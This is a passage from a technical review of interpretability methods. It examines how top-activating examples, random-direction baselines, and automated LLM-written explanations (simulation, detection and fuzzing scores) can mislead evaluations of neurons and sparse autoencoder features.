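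The samples are small, and the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. A standard calculation from the counts gives 95% intervals of about 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. These intervals are enough to show that top-activating sentences have more in common than random ones, but not that neurons and random directions are equally coherent, since the true rate for neurons could be nearly 20 percentage points higher. The counts for individual corpora are even smaller. In the novels, both annotators found a pattern in three of six neuron sets and two of six random-direction sets.

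The 14% figure also makes readers look more careful than they were, because it counts only the sets where two people agreed. In another 11 of the 29 random sets, only one annotator found a pattern. On average, a single annotator therefore found a pattern in about a third of the random sets, and in ordinary interpretability work a label often comes from one reader or one language model.

### Where the patterns come from

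Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's 768-dimensional space. A linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only the sentence's 768 numbers. The sentences farthest along a given direction are therefore in different places in each corpus and may be unrelated.

This explains why the patterns differ between corpora but not why they exist. The researchers suggest that they arise because BERT tends to place similar sentences close together. If the sentences farthest out in some direction are often neighbours, they will resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. To test this, the researchers measured each top sentence's distance to its ten nearest neighbours and to the other top sentences, then computed how much the two sets of distances overlapped, on a scale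 from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.026 for directions that annotators had found meaningful and 0.010 for the others.

That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), although it was not significant at the usual 5% level in either of the two Wikipedia corpora alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come primarily from this local similarity. The test suggests that local similarity contributes, but the overlaps seem too close to zero to support "primarily".

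Some unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. The song questions for neuron 221 resemble these outliers, so "song titles" may describe the oddest sentences on Quora better than it describes the neuron. However, outliers can't fully explain the problem, because it remained when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or even 10% of sentences.

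The remaining cause is annotator error. The six annotators averaged between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction, which suggests that some patterns depended more on the annotator than on the sentences.

### Concepts that hold everywhere and concepts that don't

None of this means that BERT's directions are meaningless. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model might represent a concept such as maths:

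- A *global* concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences about maths.
- A *dataset-level* concept has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies.
- A *local* concept is a cluster with no direction. Sentences about maths are close together, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

Ten top sentences about maths could come from any of the three. To tell them apart, the researchers needed to look at the rest of the activation range, and they used word frequencies as a rough stand-in for concepts. They took 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in every corpus. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus by activation, cut it into five equal bands and counted how often each token appeared in each band. They then checked whether the count rose at every step or fell at every step. If all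 orderings of the five counts were equally likely, this would happen with probability

$$\frac{2}{5!} = \frac{2}{120} \approx 1.7\%.$$

On average across the four corpora, about 27% of neuron–token pairs had such a steady trend in a single corpus. About 9% had one in two given corpora, about 4% in three, and 1.9% in all four. By chance, 1.7% of pairs would have a steady trend in one corpus, but only about one in 13 million would have one in all four if the corpora were independent. Of the roughly 700,000 pairs, about 13,000 had one in all four.

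BERT therefore seems to have some global directions. But the tokens with the most widespread trends were mostly a quotation mark and common words such as "can", "is" and "are", rather than words tied to a topic like "song titles". Of the pairs with a steady trend in a given corpus, only about 6% to 8% showed one in all four corpora.

A global concept can also be hard to see in a direction's top sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of a direction that mixes ten global concepts. Its top ten sentences might include one for each concept, and a reader would find no pattern even though the direction is related to all ten.

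### What the random directions rule out

Annotators found themes in the top sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, so finding a theme is almost no evidence that training gave a neuron a special role or that the model uses it to represent that theme. Neuron 221 might still have such a role, but showing this would require a different test, such as changing the neuron's activation and seeing whether the model's output changes.

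This result covers one kind of activation in one model. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a single vector per sentence, looked only informally at earlier layers, and suggested repeating the study on individual tokens. It was reasonable to hope for a better result from sparse autoencoders, since their features have a separate activation for each token and tend to look more monosemantic than neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

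One version of the control for SAEs randomises the whole language model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer language model with random weights. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of words alone would.

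Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on ordinary models and on several randomised versions, some with weights from before training and others with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation from top-activating examples. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in various texts were the ones that activated the feature.

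The scores for the trained and randomised versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model overlapped, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common. Scores fell almost to chance. The test can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it often can't show whether the structure came from training.

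The sample features show that a random network still passes on information about which word it received, and that an SAE can recover it. In one untrained model, a feature's top examples came from texts about tennis trainers, training simulators and Asics shoes, and the only active token in each was "trainers". Unlike the label "song titles" for neuron 221, which failed when the corpus changed, the label "the word *trainers*" would be accurate for this feature, but it wouldn't describe anything the network had learned.

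In an online discussion of the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several commenters defended SAEs and blamed the scoring method. One argued that single-token features are the easiest to explain, so they raise the average for random networks. Another was willing to bet that features from random networks are much worse than those from real networks when someone reads them.

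Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They measured how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens in its top examples. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed low in randomised models. Only trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still had good explanations. The paper was first titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the later title is a claim about the metrics instead. Heap and colleagues now say explicitly that they don't claim SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. The commenters' argument defends SAEs well, but it gives no reason to trust a high average explanation score.

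### Random parts inside the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. An SAE has an *encoder*, which determines how strongly each feature fires on an input, and a *decoder*, which holds one direction per feature and uses these directions to rebuild the model's internal state. The researchers tested three versions. One kept a random decoder fixed throughout training, and another did the same with a random encoder. In the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

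They trained these SAEs mainly on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. For 200 features per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation from up to 15 top-activating texts, and a second model used it to sort 50 activating texts from 50 inactive ones. The sorting accuracy was 0.87 for a restricted version and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. On a test of how well one feature picks out a known concept, the restricted version scored 0.69 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.72. On a test of whether changing features can edit one fact without disturbing others, they scored 0.73 and 0.72.

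No single restricted version matched the trained SAE on every test. Each comparison uses whichever version did well on that test, which makes the results look more damaging than they are. The 0.69 came from the frozen decoder, which scored only about 0.55 on editing. The 0.73 came from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on picking out concepts.

The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than "random" suggests. Suppose a feature starts at a random direction $r$, and training pulls it towards a useful direction $c$ at right angles to $r$, where both have length 1. The feature can move as far as

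$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,c,$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $c$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would typically have a similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. The encoder was also free to learn, and the encoder decides which texts activate a feature. It is therefore not very surprising that the features were easy to explain. On the other hand, when Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the score for picking out concepts barely changed. So the freedom of the decoder doesn't seem to account for most of the performance on those two tests.

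The random encoder is the closest equivalent to BERT's random directions, because it ranks texts by where they fall along a direction that training never adjusted. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. That is far below the 82% for BERT, but the tests are too different to compare directly. Annotators in the BERT study only had to see a pattern in the top ten, while these explanations were scored on how well they predicted activations on other texts, including texts with weaker activations.

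Whether the trained SAE's small advantages are real depends on how noisy the tests are. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran a standard set of tests with different random seeds on an SAE from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. A difference between two single runs was reliable only if it reached about 0.016 on automatic explanations, or 0.035 on picking out a concept with one feature. By that standard, the 0.03 gap in explanation accuracy is probably real, but the 0.03 gap in picking out concepts may be noise. Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs across several layers, models and restricted versions, and found that the trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on the concept and editing tests, though with only three training runs per version.

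The original abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The revised paper concludes only that the usual metrics can't establish that they do, and says that the findings are not a verdict against SAEs in general. The evidence supports the revised version. A good explanation score needs a random baseline, which some later work routinely includes. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, for example, compares every measure of how consistently SAEs learn the same directions with its value for random directions.

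### Using several datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly recommend testing interpretations on more than one dataset, which would have caught the mistake with neuron 221 immediately. Each additional corpus also reduced the share of steady word-frequency trends, from 27% with one corpus to 9% with two, 4% with three and 2% with four. The share still roughly halved at the last step, so a fifth corpus would probably have reduced it further. Numerical scores for explanations also depend on the corpus.

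The datasets have to stay separate. The activation ranges of a neuron's top ten sentences overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two BERT corpora. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more than every top sentence from the other. Pooling the two corpora in those cases would give a top ten from only one of them, and the reader would not see the conflicting pattern in the other.

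The datasets also have to differ in ways that matter for the label. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) takes top-activating samples from two sets of visual questions and reports features whose samples agree across both, such as one for the direction an object is facing. This agreement is useful evidence, but two sets of visual questions are a weaker test of a label than Quora and a collection of novels would be. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because a polysemantic neuron could respond to song titles, dated events and objects in pockets, and each corpus would then have revealed a real part of its behaviour.

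Testing a feature on more datasets doesn't replace comparing it with the random baseline. The word "trainers" is the same token on Quora, on Wikipedia and in novels, so the feature from the untrained network would get the same label in all of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes a similar distinction, treating tests on other corpora as a check on whether a description depends on the examples behind it. Passing that check doesn't show that the model learned the feature or uses it.

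Reading the top ten sentences in each of four corpora also still leaves out the ordinary activations, because all 40 sentences come from the extreme end of the range. Oikarinen and colleagues agree that the choice of dataset matters, but they think the BERT result arose because the researchers looked only at highly activating inputs.

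## Language models that write explanations from top-activating text

A few annotators can read the top-activating text for a few dozen directions, but not for every neuron in a large model. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model from the AI company OpenAI, has 307,200 neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read each neuron's top-activating text and write an explanation. They then tested each explanation by asking GPT-4 to predict the neuron's activations from it. Most later work on explaining SAE features uses some version of this procedure.

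### Explain, simulate, correlate

The researchers first ran a large sample of text through GPT-2 XL in 64-token passages and recorded the activations. The pipeline then had three steps for each neuron.

1. GPT-4 read five of the passages that activated the neuron most, with the activation listed beside each token, and wrote a short explanation.
2. Without seeing any real activations, GPT-4 used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on every token of a set of test passages, as a whole number from 0 to 10. This is *simulation*.
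3. The researchers computed the correlation between the predictions $s_i$ and the real activations $a_i$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(a_i - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}}.$$

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

OpenAI's shorter account, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, although more than 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. It also reports that people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10.

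Bills and colleagues also looked for better units in that layer. They started from random directions in activation space, then repeatedly had GPT-4 explain each direction and adjusted it to raise the explanation's score. The final average score was 0.718, higher than the scores of about 98.5% of neurons. This suggests that neurons are a poor choice of unit. But optimising for a score tends to find directions that score well because of flaws in the metric, so 0.718 probably overstates how well the explanations fit.

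A correlation also doesn't show whether the explanation captures what the neuron does for the model. For a stricter test, Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. They compared this with the change from replacing every activation with the neuron's average:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{change with simulated activations}}{\text{change with the average activation}}.$$

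A score of 1 means the model's output stayed the same, and 0 means the simulation did no better than a constant. This test takes a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### Adding the strongest passages to the test

The correlation depends heavily on the test passages. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the two scoring options in the original pipeline: *random-only*, which uses five random passages, and *top-and-random*, which uses five top-activating passages and five random ones.

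*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which applied the method to SAE features, prefers random passages in principle. But it added passages with strong activations because it scored each feature on only 640 tokens, and a random sample of that size would contain strong activations only for the most common features. Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason. A polysemantic neuron may have no short explanation that fits all its activations, so the researchers also wanted to know how well the method would work if someone solved that problem.

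The choice can matter a lot. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one kind of token, which appears once in every 10,000 tokens of ordinary text and which GPT-4 identifies perfectly. The neuron also has an activation of 2 on one token in 16, for reasons the explanation doesn't cover. The simulator predicts 10 on the rare tokens and 0 everywhere else.

A top-and-random test has 640 tokens. Five have an activation of 10, one in each of the five strong passages, 40 have an activation of 2, and the rest have 0. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.87. Over a very large random sample of text, the same predictions have a correlation of only 0.20, because weak activations account for nearly all the variance in that sample.

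The score of 0.87 depends mostly on five tokens. The score of 0.20 describes the neuron's behaviour on ordinary text, including activations that may be too weak to affect the model's output. A small test using only random passages wouldn't reveal either number, since five such passages have only about a 3% chance of containing a strong token. Top-and-random scoring includes strong passages but doesn't give them less weight, as importance sampling would, so its result doesn't describe ordinary text.

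Like the explanation scores in the previous section, the correlation needs a random baseline. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) ran simulations for 1,000 features from each of several SAEs. A randomly initialised SAE did much worse than the trained ones, but its average correlation was still clearly different from zero.

### What the best-scoring explanations got wrong

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations directly for precision and recall. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all neurons.

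One evaluation measured precision by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted an explanation and put each one in a sentence, then checking whether the neuron fired on it. A manual check found that more than 95% of these sentences were valid tests. The evaluation measured recall by searching a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and having GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the explanation.

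Average precision was 0.64, meaning that the neurons failed to fire on about a third of the text that fitted their explanations. Average recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the text on which they did fire didn't fit their explanations. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday but not in one about grocery shopping on Thursday. Another, labelled "color-related words", fired on shades of violet and pink but not on magenta.

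The simulation score didn't help to identify the better explanations among these 300. Its correlation with a combined measure of precision and recall was −0.1. All the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens correlations, so this result is only limited evidence against the score.

Huang and colleagues use a simple case to show how an explanation can score well and still be wrong. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". Half the tokens that fit the explanation don't activate the neuron. The five top passages all contain "2000", so they can't reveal the mistake. Only a random passage containing "2001" can. If a share $p$ of passages contains it, the chance of finding at least one among five is

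$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

If "2001" appears in one passage in 1,000, the test will miss the error about 99.5% of the time, and the explanation can get a perfect score.

In defence of the original method, OpenAI claimed less for it than this. It described a score of 0.8 as meaning that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so a barely active neuron counted as much as a strongly active one. This could explain some of the low recall, but not the low precision, because a neuron that responds to days of the week should fire at least weakly on "Thursday".

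They also tested whether the neurons affected the model's behaviour as their explanations suggested. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron represents years, replacing its activation with the one it had on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001". The researchers ran such tests for numbers, verbs, times and places. In each layer, they ranked neurons by how well the relevant explanation scored, replaced the activations of a growing share of them from the top of the ranking, and counted how often the output changed as predicted.

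On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons with number explanations did better than random ones, but still much worse than neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words. When neurons were chosen by correlation, the top 20% in the first layer accounted for 80% of the causal effect. So small groups of neurons did matter for these tasks, but GPT-4's explanations were a poor way to find them.

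The comparison somewhat favours the correlation method, which chose neurons using the test inputs themselves. Using single neurons as the unit of explanation also accounts for some of the failure. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron produced the predicted change in behaviour, so even a perfect description of one neuron's activations might explain little about the model's output.

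### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues applied the pipeline to SAE features and changed both the examples given to the explaining model and the test of its explanation. An SAE feature is zero on almost every token, so most of the variation in its activation depends on whether it fires at all. They therefore treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate texts where the feature fires from texts where it doesn't.

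In *detection*, a scoring model is given the explanation and several whole texts, and predicts which ones activate the feature. In a 2024 post about an early version of the work, the research group EleutherAI used five activating texts from each tenth of the activation range and 20 random non-activating texts. The later paper used ten from each tenth and 100 non-activating texts. The score therefore weights weak activations as much as strong ones and also penalizes false alarms.

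*Fuzzing* tests whether the explanation picks out the right tokens. In some activating texts, the researchers mark the tokens that activate the feature, and in others they mark random tokens. The scoring model uses the explanation to judge which texts are marked correctly. An explanation such as "the word *the*" might do well on fuzzing but badly on detection if the feature fires on "the" only in legal documents, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests.

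In the early version, EleutherAI found that the scoring model for fuzzing recognised almost none of the incorrect markings. The test had 50 correctly marked texts and 20 incorrectly marked ones, so a model that approved everything would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore reported *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on each group, which would be 50% for such a model.

Both tests cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, so it is practical to include many more texts. They also agree reasonably well with human judgment. People rated how well 81 explanations fitted particular texts, and the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Human ratings are an imperfect standard, though, because most studies collect them only for the strongest inputs, as *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out.

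### Specific and broad explanations

Paulo and colleagues tested different ways of choosing the explainer's examples on more than 500 features. Explanations written from the strongest examples had lower average detection and fuzzing scores than explanations written from examples across the whole range. Those from the strongest examples were better at rejecting texts that didn't activate the feature but missed more of the texts that did. All explanations did worse as activations weakened, but those from the strongest examples declined faster.

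Drawing activating examples at random worked about as well as drawing equally from every tenth. This makes sense if each tenth contains the same number of examples, because a random draw will then usually include some from most tenths. Looking beyond the top examples therefore matters more than the exact method of doing so.

EleutherAI uses a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" to show how an explanation can be too narrow or too broad. If "don't stop" activates the feature more strongly than "won't stop", an explainer given only the top examples will probably leave out "won't". An explainer given a more varied sample might get the rule right, or it might answer "the word *stop*", which includes uses that don't activate the feature.

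The last two columns of the table give the balanced accuracy of a scoring model that applies each explanation perfectly. The non-activating texts are random in the first of these columns, and half of them contain "stop" in the second.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Detection, random non-activating texts | Detection, half contain "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" | 60% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
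| "stop" | 100% | 20% | about 100% | 75% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With random non-activating texts, the broad explanation scores almost the same as the correct one, even though four in five texts that fit it don't activate the feature. Only about one random text in 2,500 contains "stop", so the test almost never includes a text that would expose the mistake. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in top-and-random scoring. With harder non-activating texts, the narrow explanation scores better than the broad one.

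The higher scores for explanations from varied examples may therefore be partly a product of the test, which penalises narrow explanations for every weak activation they miss but rarely penalises broad ones. EleutherAI also notes that scores should improve when the explainer's examples and the test texts come from the same distribution, as they did here. Still, the test measured something important, because most of a feature's activations are not at the top. Explanations from top examples missed more of these activations, and Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on only the strongest texts would have hidden this.

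EleutherAI recognised that random texts are a weak check on precision, so it tried texts that activate similar features instead. These are a sensible source of hard cases, but the experiment didn't fully account for similar features firing on the same text, and the group put the results in an appendix. Paulo and colleagues still listed the choice of non-activating texts as something to improve.

A more capable explainer may not remove the trade-off. If every example contains "don't stop", even a perfect explainer can't tell whether "won't stop" would also activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly higher than those from the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were similar to explanations written by a person, though these are 2024 models and current ones are much stronger.

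Some features are hard to explain from any sample of activating texts. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation when active, but has no simple pattern in its inputs. Its detection score was 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. They propose explaining such features by changing their activation and describing the effect on the model's output. On average, features with low fuzzing scores were slightly easier to explain this way, so a low score doesn't always mean a feature is meaningless.

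### Different draws, different scores

All these scores depend on a particular sample of texts, and another sample might give a different result. Van der Ben and colleagues traced 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M to the random draw of activating examples. They made five draws of ten sequences for each feature, and repeated the experiment on a larger multilingual model, Apertus-8B. They also compared four corpora (two of web text, one of Wikipedia and one of computer code), two explaining models, three paraphrases of each explanation and three SAE designs. A table in their appendix gives somewhat different figures for Pythia-160M (50% for the draw, 38% for the corpus and 2% for the design), but the draw is still the largest source of variance.

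One feature shows how unstable the scores were. Across five draws, the explainer gave it almost the same explanation, along the lines of "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 in every draw. Because the explanation barely changed, van der Ben and colleagues suspect that most of the instability came from the texts used for scoring.

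If each feature's examples were drawn independently, chance differences should mostly cancel out over about 240 features, and the average score should differ between draws by only a few hundredths. The averages for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia-160M, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus-8B, which puts the draws in the same order for both models. Something about each draw seems to have affected nearly all the features in both models, so the 59% probably includes more than the effect of which examples the explainer happened to see. A researcher who had run only one draw on Pythia-160M could have reported an average as low as −0.12 or as high as 0.52.

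Detection was the most stable test overall, but it used only the ten strongest sequences and ten random ones, so its stability doesn't show that it would work equally well on weak activations. Fuzzing was very sensitive to the wording of the explanation. On Apertus-8B, paraphrasing accounted for 57% of the variance in fuzzing scores. Average fuzzing scores were also only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so they contained little signal even apart from this noise.

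Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with several draws before using it to compare SAEs. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) uses a related check for choosing between explanations. It splits a feature's test texts in half 2,000 times and counts how often the two halves lead to different choices.

All draws came from the 100 sequences that activated each feature most, so the study can't show how much scores would vary if the examples came from the whole activation range. It also measures reliability (whether a test gives the same answer twice), not validity (whether the answer is right). For example, the misleading label "A" from the first section would score high in almost every draw from top texts.

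### Explainers that write their own tests

Validity is easier to check when researchers know the right answer in advance. Atkinson and Feucht describe the SASC method, which summarises the short phrases that most activate a unit, generates new text that fits the summary, and measures whether this text activates the unit more than unrelated text does. Its developers built artificial units that responded to known topics, and SASC recovered the right description for 88% of them. This fell to about 67% when they restricted the phrases SASC could choose from or added a lot of noise. Atkinson and Feucht note that the phrases came from the same dataset as the topics, which probably made the task easier. Real units may also have no single right description.

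SASC writes one explanation and scores it, but an explainer can also use the result to improve the explanation. In 2023, Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples, ran them through the model, and had GPT-4 revise its explanation based on the activations. This raised the scores. For the neuron that fires only on "2000", one sentence containing "2001" would be enough to correct the mistake that five random passages almost never reveal.

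Later systems let a language model decide which experiments to run. MAIA, an agent for image models, can look up the images that activate a unit most, generate new ones from a description, edit them, and use the results to plan its next test. For example, it could remove the beak from a photograph of a bird and check whether the activation drops. On artificial units with known meanings, human judges clearly preferred its descriptions to those of an earlier one-step method and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people. SAGE (2025) applies the same approach to SAE features in language models. Its agent proposes several explanations for a feature, writes new texts to test them, and revises the explanations based on how strongly the feature activates.

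These experiments test precision much better than a random sample does, because the agent can write texts that fit the explanation and see whether the unit fails to activate. Feature sensitivity, the measure that Tian and colleagues used, relies on the same idea. The experiments are less useful for recall. EleutherAI points out that a model given the explanation "stop" might write only sentences with "don't stop" and never try "won't stop". Similarly, an agent that starts from top-activating examples is unlikely to test a second meaning that nothing in those examples suggests. Showing the agent a sample of weaker activations before it writes tests could suggest that meaning.

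## Sparse autoencoder features seen over their whole activation range

An SAE feature's weaker activations may reveal a second meaning that its strongest examples don't suggest. Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer language model examined these weaker activations because the researchers thought their earlier work had relied too heavily on top examples. They had seen many neurons that looked monosemantic when strongly active but turned out to be polysemantic at weaker activations, and they wanted to know whether the same was true of SAE features.

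A feature's label can fail to match its weaker activations for two different reasons. The feature may also respond to something unrelated, which means it only appeared monosemantic. Or it may have one coherent meaning that the label describes too narrowly or too broadly, in which case a better label might fix the mismatch.

### A feature for Arabic script

One feature in the 2023 study fired on text in Arabic script, which software can recognise without anyone having to read it. The researchers gave each token $s$ the score

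$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)},$$

which is high if the token is much more common in Arabic script than in the data as a whole. They then grouped the tokens that activated the feature by activation and measured how much of each group was Arabic.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. That share was 98% where the activation was above 5 and 25% where the feature was barely active. Even 25% is about 190 times the overall rate, so the weakest activations were far from random.

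The figure of 81% counts every active token equally. The researchers also weighted each token by its activation and found that most of the feature's total activation came from Arabic text. A simplified example shows how much this weighting can matter. Suppose 230 of every 1,000 active tokens have an activation of 1 and are 25% Arabic, while the other 770 have an activation of 8 and are 98% Arabic. Arabic then makes up 81% of the active tokens, as in the real feature, but 95% of the total activation, because the weak tokens contribute less than 4% of that total.

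Some examples in a weak activation band can also look unrelated to the feature because the rule that checks them misses valid cases. For a feature that fired on DNA sequences, the researchers defined DNA as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. When they looked at random examples from several activation levels, all but two of those where the feature and the rule disagreed were DNA in a form the rule missed, such as triplets separated by spaces.

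The researchers had picked these features because they were easy to check. For a broader sample, one of them scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Each interval covered one eleventh of a unit's activation range, and he scored it against a single hypothesis about the whole unit. Intervals scoring above 8 seemed quite interpretable, while a score of 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals. A feature's hypothesis fitted its stronger activations better than its weaker ones.

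This is good evidence that features remain more interpretable than neurons below their highest activations, though it comes from one annotator. Equal-width intervals also contain different numbers of tokens. If most of a feature's activations are weak, the lowest interval may contain most of its active tokens but supply only one eleventh of the sample. Quantile sampling would give those tokens more weight.

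### Grading the Golden Gate Bridge

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, repeated the exercise on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. Their features included ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. No simple rule can recognise these concepts, so they had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations of each feature.

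The 2026 version of *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists the grades in full, from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the label cleanly identified the activating text, a 2 meant it was loosely related to that text, a 1 meant it was vaguely connected to the text or connected to another part of the passage, and a 0 meant it was irrelevant. Strong activations fitted the labels very well for all four features, and the fit got worse as activations weakened.

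Many of the weak examples were still related to the label. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The label seems incomplete rather than an illusion, because "the Golden Gate Bridge, and to a lesser extent places like it" would cover most of what the feature responds to. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the model might use activation size to represent its confidence that the concept is present, or how central the example is. They also suggest that the SAE might have separated the features imperfectly, or that the label might be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low activations.

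Other examples are harder to judge. The transit feature, which fired strongly on trains, tunnels and ferries, fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues present this as a sign that weak activations are still somewhat related to the concept. A tunnel and a through-hole have something in common, but a reader who already knows the label will often find a connection, much as annotators in the BERT study found patterns in random sentences. A grader that accepts vague relationships has the same problem. Grading random text on the same scale would show how often this happens.

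*Scaling Monosemanticity* also describes an experiment that forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is evidence that the label fits the feature's effect on the model as well as the text that activates it. But the test used an activation far above anything in ordinary text, so it doesn't help interpret weak activations.

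The four features were not a representative sample. Templeton and colleagues also graded randomly chosen features, and these fitted their labels better than neurons did. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4 and found many features whose patterns were easy to recognise from random activating examples. But they also report that a large fraction of the random activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic. Of the evidence in this section, this comes closest to showing an illusion of monosemanticity, but it is a general observation rather than a measured rate, and some of those activations may have had a meaning that nobody recognised.

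### Keeping only the largest activations

Gao and colleagues also changed the SAE design in a way that removes many weak activations. A standard SAE keeps every activation above zero, whereas their version, *TopK*, keeps only the $k$ largest on each token and sets the rest to zero.

To test whether this made the features cleaner, they used a program that writes explanations as short phrases with wildcards. The program takes a text that activates a feature, finds the shortest ending that still activates it at half strength or more, and replaces words that make no difference with wildcards. It built each explanation from up to 16 random activating examples and measured recall on another 16. Explanations of TopK features had more than 1.5 times the recall of explanations for a standard SAE with the same number of features and a similar number active at once. Their precision was slightly lower,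 at more than 0.9 times the standard SAE's.

A simple phrase accounted for a much larger share of the activations of TopK features. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations, which seems reasonable. However, the program recognises only patterns of particular words, so the result may not hold for features with more abstract meanings.

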